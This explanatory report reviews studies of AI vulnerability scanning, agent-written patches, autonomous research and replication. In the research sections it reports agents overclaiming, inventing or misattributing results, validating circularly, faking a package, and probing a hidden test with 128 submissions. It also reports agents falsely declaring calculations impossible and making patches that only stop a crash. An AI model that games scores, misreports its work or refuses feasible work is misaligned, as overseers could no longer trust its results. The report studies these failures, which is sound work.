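Simecek and colleagues tested ten small or cheap models, four times each, on HoF-Bench, a set of 95 vulnerabilities that AISLE's own system had found. The vulnerabilities weren't selected for being detected inconsistently, but in 62% of the cases where a model found one at all, it did so in only some of its four runs. Four runs of the best model found 65 vulnerabilities, while one run from each of four leading models together found 68 on average. Twelve runs split across three cheap models found 70 and cost about half as much as the best model's four runs.

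Mixing models helps because their blind spots only partly overlap. The programmer Dan Luu saw the opposite effect in September 2026, after telling agents to test their code by comparing two versions of it. Where the comparison could have caught a bug, the agents wrote the same buggy code twice.

Different models can miss the same flaw. Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection*, tested six models on four add-ons for the website software WordPress, each with a known flaw that the researchers had confirmed they could exploit. The models' overall detection rates ranged from 35% to 63%, but all six missed the flaw in an add-on for displaying images every time. The researchers ran five prompts three times on each model, so this add-on's flaw was missed in 90 attempts, including 36 in which the prompt named the right type of flaw.

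Agreement between runs does not show that a scan is complete either. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (Tal, Kloos and colleagues, 2026), one version of Claude Opus 4.6 gave stable results over five scans of a small web application, but every scan missed all the flaws on the benchmark's list that would let an attacker reach files outside the intended folder. False alarms can be just as stable. All 25 model runs on another application reported a database attack through a function that only printed its input. The benchmark's list of flaws came from Snyk's own commercial scanner, so the scores measure agreement with that product.

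Wu, Eykholt and colleagues (2026), in *The History Is the Detector*, compared IBM's scanner with three others on an old version of wolfSSL, a heavily audited encryption library. The developers later disclosed 64 vulnerabilities in that version. IBM's scanner found 33 with its better model, and the others found 22, 15 and 3. All the systems together found 43. The comparison covers only one library and comes from the makers of the winning scanner, but it suggests that a single AI scan can easily miss half of the flaws in such code.

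A clean report is better evidence against many flaws than against one. If a program had ten flaws and a scanner had an independent 50% chance of finding each, the scanner would miss all ten about once in 1,000 scans. If the program had just one flaw, which may be all an attacker needs, the scanner would miss it half the time.

### Estimating what every run missed

Biologists can estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in the next catch. The same method can estimate how many flaws there are in a piece of software. Suppose two independent scans each find 20 flaws, and 10 of the flaws appear in both. The second scan caught half of what the first had found, so it probably caught about half of all the flaws, which would make 40 in total.

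Wu and colleagues used *Chao2*, a version of this method for more than two catches. They scanned Pillow, a Python image library, ten times with the same small model, gpt-5-mini. Each scan reported a similar number of suspicious locations, between 125 and 147, but the ten scans together reported 243 different ones. Only 56 appeared in every scan, and 55 appeared in just one.

Chao2 estimates how many locations no scan has reported yet. If m is the number of scans, Q₁ the number of locations reported exactly once and Q₂ the number reported exactly twice, the estimate is

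(m − 1)/m × Q₁² / (2Q₂)

Many locations seen only once suggest that many others remain unseen, while many seen twice suggest that the scans are starting to run out of new ones. Wu and colleagues estimated a total of about 302, which implies that 23 locations appeared exactly twice:

9/10 × 55² / (2 × 23) ≈ 59

Adding these 59 to the 243 gives 302. By this estimate, ten scans found about 80% of what the scanner would eventually report, and a typical single scan found about 44%.

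The formula works best if every location has the same chance of appearing in a scan. If the chances differ, the estimate tends to be too low, because locations with a very small chance rarely show up in the scans. The chances clearly differed in Pillow, where some locations appeared in every scan and others in only one. The estimate of 302 is therefore closer to a minimum, unless false alarms inflated it.

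However, these are only locations where the model thought it saw a flaw. The repeated scans stopped before the stage where IBM's system runs the program to test each finding. In scans of 14 other projects, 2,125 findings reached that stage. The system rejected 1,099 of them and obtained runtime evidence, such as a crash, for 644. The other 382 were supported only by reasoning about the code.

False alarms can inflate the estimate a lot because the formula squares the number of one-off findings. If 20 of the 55 one-off locations in Pillow were random mistakes, removing them would cut the estimate of unseen locations from 59 to 24. Such mistakes are plausible, because in Snyk's tests half of the models' reports outside the reference list appeared in only one of five scans, while 85% of those on the list appeared in all five.

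The estimate also omits every fault that the scanner could never report. The old version of Pillow contained 21 vulnerabilities that became public later:

| What happened in the ten scans | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| The scanner never selected the code for review | 14 |
| A filter removed the code before the model saw it | 2 |
| The model reviewed the code but never reported it | 1 |
| At least one scan reported it | 4 |

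The ten scans found 4 of the 21 vulnerabilities (19%), although they had found an estimated 80% of what the scanner would ever report. IBM's scanner uses rules drawn from past vulnerabilities to choose which code the model reviews, and it had no suitable rule for eight of the 21. Like a persistently broken run, such a gap limits how far repeated scans can reduce the number of missed vulnerabilities.

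Comparing the findings of different scanners could reveal some of these gaps, but not the ones they all share. In wolfSSL, for example, four of the 21 vulnerabilities that every scanner missed were in assembly code and a header file that none of them could process.

### When fuzzing finds nothing

*Fuzzing* means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes or other errors. If a fuzzer finds none, the tester has no bugs whose overlaps could be counted. But fuzzers usually record which parts of the program each input reaches, and the tester can apply similar reasoning to those records.

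Lee and Böhme (2026), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, define *residual risk* as the probability that the next input reveals a bug. They cap it at the probability that the next input reaches new code. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the standard estimate of that cap while working on Germany's naval Enigma cipher (*When To Stop Fuzzing*, The Fuzzing Book). The tester divides the number of code blocks that exactly one input has reached by the total number of inputs. If a fuzzer has tried 10 million inputs and 50 blocks have each been reached by exactly one of them, the estimate is 5 in a million.

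The same calculation works for the Pillow scans. With 55 one-off locations in ten scans, an eleventh scan should report about 5.5 new ones.

Code blocks depend on each other, which can make the estimate too high. An input that enters a new function may reach thirty new blocks at once, and the formula counts them as thirty separate discoveries. Lee and Böhme developed a method that accounts for this dependence. An estimate that is too high may make the tester continue longer than necessary, but that is safer than stopping too early.

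A more serious problem is that many modern fuzzers keep inputs that reached new code and generate variations on them, so earlier inputs are not a random sample of later ones. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating residual risk in greybox fuzzing*, explain that residual risk can't be estimated directly for such fuzzers. They recommend using the probability of reaching new code as an upper limit on that risk, with statistical methods suited to an ongoing search. They also write that some residual risk remains however long a fuzzer runs without finding an error.

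The upper limit assumes that any input exposing a new bug would also run code the fuzzer hasn't reached. The calculation could therefore miss a bug in code the fuzzer has already run if only one rare value triggers it. It could also miss a flaw that causes no visible error. Wu and colleagues point out that a program may appear to work normally when an attacker tricks it into running a command. Finally, residual risk describes the fuzzer's next input, whereas an attacker can study the program before choosing an input.

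### Reviewing every file

An AI scan has no equally dependable record of what it covered, because a model can open a file without checking it properly. But making sure the model reaches every file seems to help. PentesterLab (2026), a security training site, describes a test by Eddie Zhang on phpIPAM, a program for managing network addresses. The program contained an unpublished vulnerability, so models could not have memorised it. An autonomous agent ran for almost 12 hours without finding it, and leading models found it inconsistently. A model on a local computer found it every time when simple software took it through the code file by file. Almost every model recognised the vulnerability when the review reached the right file.

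This was a single vulnerability, and the thorough review used twice as much text as the autonomous agent's search. Still, the result suggests that capable models miss some vulnerabilities because they don't look in the right place. A later issue of PentesterLab's newsletter covers a company that used open models to find six vulnerabilities in the web server NGINX. The company found that its models needed much less detailed guidance than they had a few months before, but it still had to decide where they should look.

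A model can read the right file and still miss the vulnerability. HoF-Bench gave every model the files that contained the vulnerability, but the models missed 11 of the 95 vulnerabilities in all forty runs that also included a short briefing on the code. Nine of the 11 were in C, a language used for much basic software. Over four of these runs, the median model missed 69% of the vulnerabilities in C but only 19% of those in JavaScript. A clean scan of JavaScript may therefore deserve more confidence than an equally thorough one of C. These figures come from cheap models, and stronger ones may do better.

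Finding one flaw in a file doesn't show that the rest of the file is safe either. *MultiVulnBench* (Gupta, Pushkar and colleagues) found that models detected a file's only vulnerability almost perfectly, but the share they found fell sharply as the number in a file grew.

A useful report would list the code the scanner left out and the findings it could not test. Wu and colleagues separate findings that failed a test from those that were never tested. Their scans of the 14 projects left 808 findings untested, 704 of them in the operating system FreeBSD. If they had counted these as harmless, FreeBSD would have looked safer only because they had not finished testing it.

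### Patches that only stop the crash

After a scanner finds a flaw, a developer may ask an agent to fix it, hoping the attack will no longer work. The agent can make the attack fail without removing the flaw.

*PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li et al., 2026) describes a vulnerability in mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language. When a program passes 15 or more arguments to a function, mruby's compiler should pack them into an array. In one situation the compiler miscounted and left them unpacked. The part of mruby that runs the program still treated them as an array, so it used an ordinary value as the array's address and read the wrong memory.

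The agent added a check at the point of the crash to see whether the value was really an array. This stopped the reported crash, but the compiler still miscounted, and a similar operation elsewhere could still read the wrong memory. If the first argument happened to be an array, the check passed and the program continued with the wrong data, without any sign of an error.

Shen and colleagues tested 11 agents on 213 patching tasks. The top three agents stopped the original crash in over 97% of tasks. When the researchers tried other inputs that triggered the same flaw, the success rate fell to between 75% and 82%. It fell to about half when they also required the program to keep working correctly on normal inputs. Across all 11 agents, checking only the original crash inflated the success rate by a factor of 1.83 on average.

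The researchers chose vulnerabilities whose proper fix lies outside the functions listed in the crash report, so these tasks probably lead to more superficial patches than most would. They also compared each program's results with those of a reference patch, which could penalise an agent that found a different but acceptable fix.

Sometimes the tests don't include an attack. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to repair a program that built a system command from a user's input. The agent limited the input's length and renamed some variables, but left the dangerous command in place. The program passed because the tests used only harmless inputs.

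Bai and colleagues examined 1,030 attempts by seven agent systems to repair or write code securely. They confirmed 170 cases in which the code passed the available checks but was vulnerable. In 82 of these the agent had left out a necessary protection, in 52 it had introduced a new vulnerability, and in 36 its protection was inadequate. Reviewers looked only at code that automatic security checks had flagged, so there may have been more cases. Every system used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so these numbers don't measure how often current agents make the same mistakes.

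A patch can also stop an attack by breaking the program so that it no longer runs. IBM's system guards against this by checking that the attack fails with the patch in place and succeeds again once the system removes the patch. All 23 patches that Wu and colleagues tested met both conditions, though 12 of them were for practice programs. The agent's patch for mruby would probably pass too, because removing its check would bring back the original crash.

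## How often does AI-assisted research turn a broken experiment into a finding?

When an AI agent carries out a whole study, a fault can produce the result the requester hoped for. The fault only has to hide an effect if the requester hopes there is none, but it has to create one if the requester hopes to find one. It could do so, for example, by making the rival method in a comparison perform badly, or by testing an idea on data built on the assumption that the idea is true.

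Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) documented both kinds of fault in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*. They built 100 research tasks from published papers in seven fields and withheld the papers' conclusions. Seventy tasks described what the field believed and what remained unresolved, and the agent had to choose its own method. The other 30 gave it a score to improve. Eight models attempted each task once, for a total of 800 runs. The models were Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2, MiniMax M3 and Qwen3.7 Max.

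### Bugs that hide an effect

In one run, MiniMax M3 studied whether a resting battery's voltage reveals how much material its negative electrode has lost. The agent's simulation implied that the electrode would have to lose 122% of its material before the voltage showed it, which is impossible. The agent concluded that the damage was "essentially undetectable" and called this a critical finding against the published paper. Its code contained a tenfold unit error. If nothing else was wrong, correcting that error would make the loss detectable at about 12%.

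DeepSeek V4 Pro rebuilt tauFisher, a published method that estimates the time on the body's internal clock from gene activity, and tested it on artificial data. The rebuilt program estimated about 11.5 hours for every sample. Its estimates were within two hours of the truth 16.7% of the time, the same rate as guessing (4 hours out of 24). This strongly suggests the program was broken, but the agent interpreted it as a discovery about which features of real biological data the method relies on.

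An experiment can also miss an effect without a coding mistake. MiniMax M3 tested a method for guiding a robot's grip. It used images of 64 by 64 pixels and 12 rounds of training, while the original researchers had used 4056 by 3040 pixels and 139 rounds. The agent's version failed on all 50 test bins, compared with a published success rate of 82–91%. The agent listed the differences in image size and training, but still declared the hypothesis "falsified in its strong form".

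A sceptic of the published methods would have welcomed all three conclusions and had less reason than the methods' inventors to look for the unit error, although nobody had asked these agents for a null result.

### Faults that create an effect

Another agent asked whether a simple, interpretable model could forecast a building's heating and cooling load as well as a neural network. The simple model's error was 22.4% lower. But the neural network had hardly learned anything, explaining 7.6% of the variation in the data when, as the agent noted, more than 60% is typical. In its review of its own paper, the agent wrote that "the headline finding is therefore uninterpretable". It left the 22.4% in the abstract and did not retrain the network.

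In a similar comparison, MiniMax M3 gave the simple model recent values of the quantity to be predicted and withheld them from the neural network. The simple model's error was about an eighth of the network's. The agent's own analysis then showed that the most recent value was the most useful input, so the comparison had mostly measured the advantage of having that value.

A bug in these comparisons can hide a real effect by breaking the new method, but it can just as easily create a false one by breaking the old method.

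In *circular validation*, the test assumes what it is supposed to show. GLM-5.2 had to learn the behaviour of a simulated system from noisy observations. It wrote the known equations and the exact constant that had generated the data into its program, and its forecasts had zero error. Readers are more likely to suspect an error of exactly zero than an improvement of 22.4%, which looks like an ordinary result.

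### What the rates count

Fei and colleagues flagged "overclaiming and selective narrative" in 78.1% of the 800 analyses, and circular validation or reliance on shortcuts in 69.0%. They define the first category as exaggerating findings while concealing negative results or failed attempts, but their example shows they apply it more widely. An agent raised an image detector's score from 0.015 to 0.150 and reported a "9.8× improvement", though a usable detector needs well over 0.5. The agent disclosed that both scores were low, so the 78.1% is not the share of analyses that hid null results.

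To get these figures, experts read complete runs and sorted the faults they saw into 45 patterns. Three experts then labelled 50 runs and refined the definitions until they largely agreed. Claude Opus 5 judged the full set. It wrote a long critique of each run, and could read the run's logs, code and data and repeat calculations. In a second pass, a model matched each criticism to one of the patterns.

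On the 50 runs that experts labelled, they had also flagged 85% of the patterns the judge flagged, and the judge found 81% of the patterns they flagged. These figures are averages over all the patterns, so the judge's accuracy on overclaiming alone could be higher or lower.

The judge also had a quota to meet. A checking program normally rejected any critique with fewer than 28 separate issues, and the judge then had to find at least five more. The researchers allowed shorter critiques for some simple failures and told the judge to give credit for good work. Still, a judge that must find 28 faults will probably include some that a busy human reviewer would let pass. The judge's agreement with experts shows that it applied the categories much as they did, but it doesn't show how a good human study would score under the same quota.

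Each model attempted the same 100 tasks, so the numbers below are both counts and percentages:

| Fault | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Overclaiming | 69 (GPT-5 mini) | 88 (Gemini 3.5 Flash) |
| Circular validation or shortcuts | 64 (GLM-5.2) | 74 (MiniMax M3, Gemini 3.5 Flash) |
| Naming a serious flaw without fixing it | 60 (Gemini 3.5 Flash) | 92 (Qwen3.7 Max) |
| Invented or untraceable evidence | 13 (GLM-5.2) | 61 (GPT-5 mini) |
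| Invented results | 3 (Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5) | 36 (Qwen3.7 Max) |

The rate of made-up results varies a great deal between models, but overclaiming and circularity vary little. Claude Opus 4.8 almost never made up a result, yet the judge flagged overclaiming in 86 of its runs. Choosing a more honest model may therefore do little about experiments that could not have failed. Gemini's low figure for unfixed flaws may only mean that it noticed fewer flaws, since the judge found its self-review superficial in 54 runs, compared with 18 for Opus 4.8.

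### Five studies that agents designed themselves

In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) gave agents even more freedom. A person set only a broad area, societal problems that can be studied with open data. GPT-6.1 Sol then chose a question, ran the study on a laptop and wrote the paper. Another model criticised its shortlist of questions, and Claude Opus 5.5, which had access to all the records, reviewed the first draft. Fujimura reported five consecutive runs from October 2026, including a pilot that the original plan had excluded. He disclosed that he added the pilot after seeing three of the later results.

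Four of the studies used *satellite embeddings*, lists of numbers that an AI model produces to summarise a year of satellite images of each place. In the first, the agent compared each place's embeddings from one year to the next to detect changes in US tree cover. It tested whether certain corrections to these comparisons made detection more accurate, and found no consistent improvement.

The reviewer pointed out that there had been little to correct, so the null result was largely predictable. Similarly, a spelling checker that works perfectly will change almost nothing in a text with hardly any mistakes, which reveals little about how it would do on a bad text. A positive control would have added a known distortion to the data and tested whether the corrections removed it. The final paper also acknowledged that dividing the data differently reversed all the comparisons between corrected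 and uncorrected scores.

The last study had the opposite problem. The agent was trying to match wetlands that flood in similar ways, and it tested whether adding the embeddings to its data on terrain, surface water and drainage improved the matches. The matches appeared to improve, but two kinds of negative control that the agent had planned changed the result as much as the real embeddings did. One kind scrambled the embeddings, which should have destroyed any useful information about the wetlands, and the other changed only the random starting values.

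Before it saw the results, the agent had written a rule for how to qualify its claim in such a case, but it presented the improvement in the abstract without applying the rule. After the reviewer objected, the agent rewrote the main result as "an increment attributable to the embeddings was not established".

The reviewer had rerun the study and reproduced the paper byte for byte, so repeating the calculation could not have revealed this mistake. Someone had to compare the abstract with the agent's own records, which contained the evidence against the claim.

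The other three drafts had related faults. One draft's finding followed largely from the mathematics of the forecasts the agent was studying. Another used the same database as the truth and as the source of its simulated checks. A third put the largest of four estimates first and omitted some planned comparisons that gave different results. The reviewer made 40 criticisms across the five drafts, and the agent accepted 29 fully and 11 partly.

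So the code worked, but all five first drafts had an interpretation problem. However, five runs of one research model are a small sample, and every reviewer was an AI model. No reviewer with access to the records checked the corrected versions. Two other AI models later read only the final papers, and in 19 of their 20 reviews they judged the main answer partly predictable from the design. Claude Opus 5.5 also drafted Fujimura's own report on the project.

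### Papers graded by the original researchers

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), first posted in July, reports two case studies. The team took the central question from each of two unpublished conference papers, gave it to Claude Opus 4.8 with six days and $3,000 of model use, and asked the original papers' authors to grade the results. The reviewers rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

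One task was to design a detector for *distribution shift*, which occurs when the data a model receives in use differ from the data it was trained on. The agent tried six approaches on small tests and gave up on all of them within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that no detector of this kind could work. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original study, called this step "a huge leap" and compared it to proving a general claim by example.

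The person who set this task hoped for a working detector, but a null result was still convenient for an agent that had to deliver a paper. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they gave the agent no option to abstain, which may have encouraged it to turn failed attempts into a negative finding.

Repeating the experiment on a second model seemed to reverse the negative finding, but the agent checked the statistics and found an error. That was good practice, but people check this kind of result most carefully. The six early failures deserved the same attention.

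The team found no significant attempt to hide or misrepresent experiments. If anything, the agents gave up attractive claims they had started with. Assistants working under the main agent misreported results five times, and the main agent caught it each time. These results differ from the 78.1% rate, but two papers are too few to contradict a rate measured over 800 runs. The tasks, budgets and standards also differed, and other AI tools repeatedly reviewed the work of the agents in the case studies.

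A rerun of the detector task with GPT-5.6 Sol also ended in a negative result from experiments that were too small. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had answered the same questions in their own way, which may have made them harsher. Some of the team's core members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly, which they disclose as a possible bias.

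### Missed findings

In both case studies, nobody knew for certain what a sound experiment would have found. *FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by asking agents to rediscover published results. Each of the 30 main tasks came from a paper about how language models behave, and the agent received the question and data but not the method or conclusion. The best system, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, scored 46.7 out of 100 on a measure that combines the share of its claims that were right with the share of the published claims it found. These agents date from August 2025, so current ones may do considerably better.

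Wang and colleagues traced each error to one of four stages: planning, writing the code, running the experiment and drawing the conclusion. Planning and conclusions accounted for most of the errors in all four systems. In planning, agents typically chose a method that could not isolate the effect or drifted from the question. In their conclusions, they made claims that their data did not support or overlooked part of a pattern. One agent saw accuracy fall as the relevant text moved deeper into a long document, but missed that it rose again near the end.

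In one task, agents had to test whether GPT-3.5 predicted higher medical costs and longer hospital stays for some racial groups. The original researchers removed every sign of race from the patients' notes, recorded the model's answers, and then added back a single racial label. Some agents added a label to notes that still contained clues to the patient's real race, which could blur any difference between the labels. One agent reported no reliable difference in predicted costs, contrary to the published finding.

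According to its own report, another run did remove the clues. It asked GPT-3.5 about 100 patients, presenting each one under five racial labels, but only 182 of the 500 answers were readable. Comparing two labels required a readable answer for the same patient under both. If the unreadable answers were spread randomly, that left about 13 patients per comparison.

Average predicted costs were $300 to $1,833 higher for the other groups than for white patients, when a typical cost was $25,000. None of the differences was statistically significant, and the agent concluded that the model did not disproportionately predict higher costs for any group. It mentioned the lost answers only as a limitation. A hospital that wanted to use the model would have welcomed this conclusion, but with so few patients, a difference of several per cent could easily have gone undetected.

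### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

An agent can also run a sound experiment but report a number from a different one. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) examined this problem in the papers that agents wrote for *Into the Unknown*, the benchmark of open scientific problems. The benchmark's AI judge had passed only 21 of 135 submissions for integrity.

The researchers traced 256 numerical claims from 18 submissions by hand. Of the numbers without proper support, about four in five existed in the agent's files but came from the wrong experiment, measure or run. The rest had no source. A program that only checked whether a number appeared in the files would have accepted 87–95% of the misattributed ones.

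A wrong source could make a failed run look like a success, for instance if an agent reported the accuracy of an earlier version that had worked. The four-in-five figure doesn't show how often this happened, or whether the mistakes favoured the agents' conclusions, as most of the serious statistical errors in psychology did.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also ran an automatic tracing program on 99 submissions and found that agents differed widely in how many of their numbers it could trace. At least one agent's headline numbers passed the official judge even though the program could not trace most of that agent's numbers. An untraced number is not necessarily wrong, because people could trace more than half of those the program could not.

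When the researchers regraded 30 submissions with a different judge model and different software, twice as many passed. This is a reason to be careful with the 78.1% and 69.0% figures, which also depend on one judge model and one set of instructions.

The percentages in these studies count faults in runs, or errors in claims, on tasks the researchers selected. They don't measure the share of research tasks in which a broken experiment gives the hoped-for answer, since an agent can overclaim after a sound experiment and a broken experiment can give an unwelcome answer. To estimate that share, someone would have to sample ordinary research requests, record what each requester hoped for, break the method in realistic ways and count how often the hoped-for answer still came out.

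### Knowing the hoped-for answer

Some agents in the 800 runs had found the original paper or its results, so they had the expected answer. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the temperatures at which four compounds break down, and set its program to adjust a model until the model reproduced them. The model matched all four to within about a tenth of a degree, and the agent reported that it had discovered the mechanism behind them. An automatic grader gave the conclusion 0.9 out of 1 for agreement with the paper.

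Fei and colleagues flagged reasoning towards a fixed outcome in 39.2% of analyses. The count ranged from 19 runs for GPT-5 mini to 55 for Claude Opus 4.8. They did not compare agents that knew the answer with agents that didn't, so the agents might have designed equally circular tests without knowing it.

In the case studies of the two rejected papers, the agents could consult several AI reviewing tools. The most lenient tool recommended accepting early drafts, while the others were much more critical. Both agents gave the lenient review too much weight and cited it in their final reports. This looks like a preference for good news, but the agents may have been poor at judging which reviewer to trust.

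A direct test would give agents the same data with the same hidden bug and vary only what the requester says they hope to find. It could be modeled on the experiment in which applicants for research jobs caught a coding error more often when it produced an unexpected result. An agent in one of Fujimura's development runs chose to study a closely related question, whether agents check less when results support a hypothesis. Fujimura lists that study's title but not its result.

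The test needs a bug that agents catch only some of the time. When Matter compared two wordings of the request to set up software with an unobtainable package, agents faked the package every time. Because that rate could not go any higher, the comparison might have hidden a preference that would show up on an easier task.

### False confidence in safety

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a May 2026 paper, argues that if AI agents carry out this research, undetected errors could produce false confidence that a system is safe.

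A company might ask agents to study whether a new training method makes a model deceive its users, and hope that it does not. A test that is too small, or that never creates a situation in which deception would benefit the model, will find no deception. If many agents run similar tests with similar weaknesses, the company will have many reassuring results that all depend on the same assumption.

Fei and colleagues found overclaiming and circular validation among the ten most common faults of every model they tested, so a second model asked to check the first one's work may have the same faults. The agent that gave up on the shift detector concluded from six small failures that no such detector could work. This disappointed the requester, but in a search for deception, overgeneralizing in the same way would produce the hoped-for answer.

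However, many of the errors were detected. The judge found that in 82.5% of the 800 analyses, the agent had identified a serious flaw in its own work and then left its conclusion unchanged. AI reviewers raised many of the same objections to the two rejected papers as the human experts did, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. In Fujimura's series, the agent changed its main claim after a reviewer compared the abstract with the controls. A company could prevent many such errors by refusing to accept a report until someone has resolved the objections in it.

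These results count only errors that a judge or reviewer noticed, so they can't show how many went unnoticed. Fei and colleagues also flagged runs in which the agent's final check missed a fatal flaw, and these made up 62.8% of the total. The two rejected papers don't show that AI reviewers can recognise good research, because, as Kirgis and colleagues point out, a reviewer that rejected everything would have given the same verdicts.

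Agents do better when a program can score the result. Kirgis and colleagues cite an experiment in which agents improved a method for training a stronger model under a weaker one's supervision, and outperformed a limited human comparison. But a score protects against broken work only if the agent can't tune its work to the score. In one of the 800 runs, GLM-5.2 sent 128 submissions to the scoring service to find the settings that did best on the supposedly hidden test. Researchers can check an agent's claim that a model has no hidden aims only on models in which they planted such an aim themselves.

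## When can a refutation be trusted?

As in the dispute over eye movements and memory, a failed replication may mean that the original finding is false or that the replication was faulty. It may also mean that both experiments were sound and the effect depends on a condition that differed between them.

Psychologists argued over these explanations after the Open Science Collaboration, a group of about 270 researchers, repeated 100 published studies. *Estimating the Reproducibility of Psychological Science* (2015) reported that 97 of the original studies had found a significant effect, and that only 35 of those effects were significant again. If all the effects had been real and as large as first reported, about 89 should have been.

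Daniel Gilbert and three colleagues replied in *Science* in 2016 that many of the replications had not been faithful. In one original study, Israelis imagined the consequences of military service, whereas in the replication, Americans imagined the consequences of a honeymoon. They also noted that about 60% of replications succeeded when the original researchers had endorsed the plan beforehand, compared with 15% of the others. The plans that weren't endorsed may have been worse, but researchers who doubted their own findings could also have been reluctant to endorse any plan.

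Ebersole, Mathur and colleagues tested the objection in *Many Labs 5* (2020). They chose ten of the studies whose original authors had raised concerns about the replication plan, revised the plans, and had experts review them before collecting data. Several laboratories then ran each study with both the old plan and the revised one, using a median of about 1,280 participants per study. On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 is the maximum, the median effect was 0.04 with the old plans and 0.05 with the revised ones, compared with 0.37 in the original studies.

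Flaws in the old plans therefore don't explain why most of these ten replications failed. The test could not rule out every difference in conditions as a cause, because an effect that existed only at the time and place of the original study would not appear under either plan.

### Replications by AI agents

AI agents reduce the resources needed for replication, partly by running smaller experiments. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) trained an agent called Faraday on figures from well-known machine learning papers and tested it on papers that apply AI to science. Faraday received the paper with the figure removed and had 60 minutes and one-seventh of a graphics processor, so it often had to scale the experiment down.

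Faraday scored higher than Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 60% of the test tasks, but it still failed to replicate several results that Falck and colleagues believe were rigorous and honestly reported. They therefore do not claim that any of its failures point to a fundamental problem in the original research.

Every agent they tested also scored lower on more recent papers. The researchers suspect that the models' training data contains less about these papers, and that the original experiments used more computing power, which makes them harder to scale down. Neither reason has anything to do with whether a paper is right.

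Faraday's training could also discourage it from refuting claims. An AI judge grades its work against the original figure, and two of the five criteria are how closely the new figure matches and how well the replication supports the paper's claim. An agent that carefully showed a famous result to be false would probably lose points on both.

Agents can also fake a successful replication, so a match with the published figure doesn't prove that the agent tested the claim. One task was to train a small neural network to produce a regular pulse. When the training failed at first, Faraday's coding assistant tried to build the network by hand, but Faraday stopped it and found a way to train it properly. On the same task without Faraday, GPT-5.5 steered the network towards the expected behaviour and then picked a moment in training that showed it.

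### Reproducing known results first

In Huang (2026), *Grounded autonomous scrutiny at scale*, agents running Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reproduce 111 published physics papers. All the papers relied mainly on Quantum ESPRESSO, a free program that calculates the properties of materials from quantum mechanics. Early in the project, the agents often skipped a calculation after wrongly declaring that the program could not do it.

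Huang gave the agents two files of reference notes and required them to consult the notes before declaring anything impossible. On the same 15 papers, the agents no longer made false refusals, and they attempted calculations of atomic vibrations for five papers instead of three. Because Huang added the notes and the rule at the same time, the test can't separate their effects.

Without being asked, the agents raised 88 substantive criticisms of 47 of the papers. Huang mainly checked when each criticism arose. A keyword program, whose results one person partly checked by hand, found that 85 of the 88 appeared only after the agent had run a calculation. A language model that reclassified them without seeing the earlier labels put the number at 63. Both counts concern timing, so they don't show how many of the criticisms are right.

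Repeating the work on a second computer gave some evidence that the agents' complaints were consistent. Agents reproduced 12 papers on both machines and raised overlapping kinds of complaint about seven of them. For two of those seven, the only overlap was that the agents' own calculations failed to converge. The same model ran on both machines, so it could have made the same mistake twice.

One of the criticisms has much better support. A 2016 paper gave 571 millielectronvolts as the gap between two energy levels in tungsten disulphide, and the agent got 429. The agent had also calculated the gap for a similar material, molybdenum disulphide, which served as a positive control, and came within 2% of the paper's figure. Laboratory measurements for tungsten disulphide are between 400 and 410 millielectronvolts, much closer to the agent's figure than to the paper's.

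Reproducing results known to be right is a good control for any replicator, human or AI, because it measures how often the replicator fails when there is nothing to refute. Suppose an agent reproduces 75% of known results and always fails on false ones. It is then four times as likely to fail if a result is false as if it is true. If a paper had a 10% chance of being wrong before the attempt, one failure raises that chance to about 31%. For an agent that reproduces 98% of known results, the same failure would raise it to about 85%.

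Huang's agents came within 5% of the published value for 75.8% of the 571 numerical claims they checked. This is only a rough guide to their reliability, because some of the published values may be wrong and the agents chose which claims to attempt. The known results used to test an agent should also resemble the disputed one, as with any positive control.

Even a close match with known results can mislead. Huang and an agent spent about a week repairing an old simulation program for a more detailed study of a single paper about very small transistors. Several of the program's bugs cancelled each other out at the device dimensions used in the paper, so they could not be found by comparing results with the published numbers. Huang and the agent had to try other dimensions to separate the bugs.

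Other agents then used the repaired program to write a six-page critique of the paper. They argued that the paper's claims for the smallest transistor fail once the contacts have any realistic electrical resistance, which the paper had set to zero. The agents also misinterpreted one of their own vibration calculations by fitting a straight line to three points that should follow a curve according to the physics. A workshop reviewer noticed this by reading the text. Correcting the error did not change the main conclusion, but the error shows that an agent can run a real calculation and still draw the wrong criticism from it.

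### A correct disproof of the wrong statement

Mathematicians can avoid some of these doubts by writing a disproof in Lean, a formal language in which a small program called the *kernel* checks every step. A disproof that the kernel accepts is correct for the formal statement, but that statement may not be the one the mathematician meant to disprove.

In a 1991 competition problem, 997 points lie in a plane and the midpoint of each pair is coloured red. The task is to prove that there are at least 1,991 red points. An early formal version did not require the 997 points to be different. If they are all in the same place, there is only one red point, so the formal statement is false. A computer could disprove it without finding anything wrong with the original problem.

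This example comes from Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, an audit of five collections of formal problems. The audit also describes proofs that the kernel never checked. In Lean versions before 4.20.0, a bug could drop a theorem without showing an error. At least three proofs claimed for the AI system DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this bug.

A *misformalisation* is a formal statement that does not say what the informal mathematical statement meant. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public collection of 7,559 Lean statements, started by Google DeepMind, that includes 1,642 open research problems. Its maintainers have corrected 291 misformalisations, which they divide into three levels:

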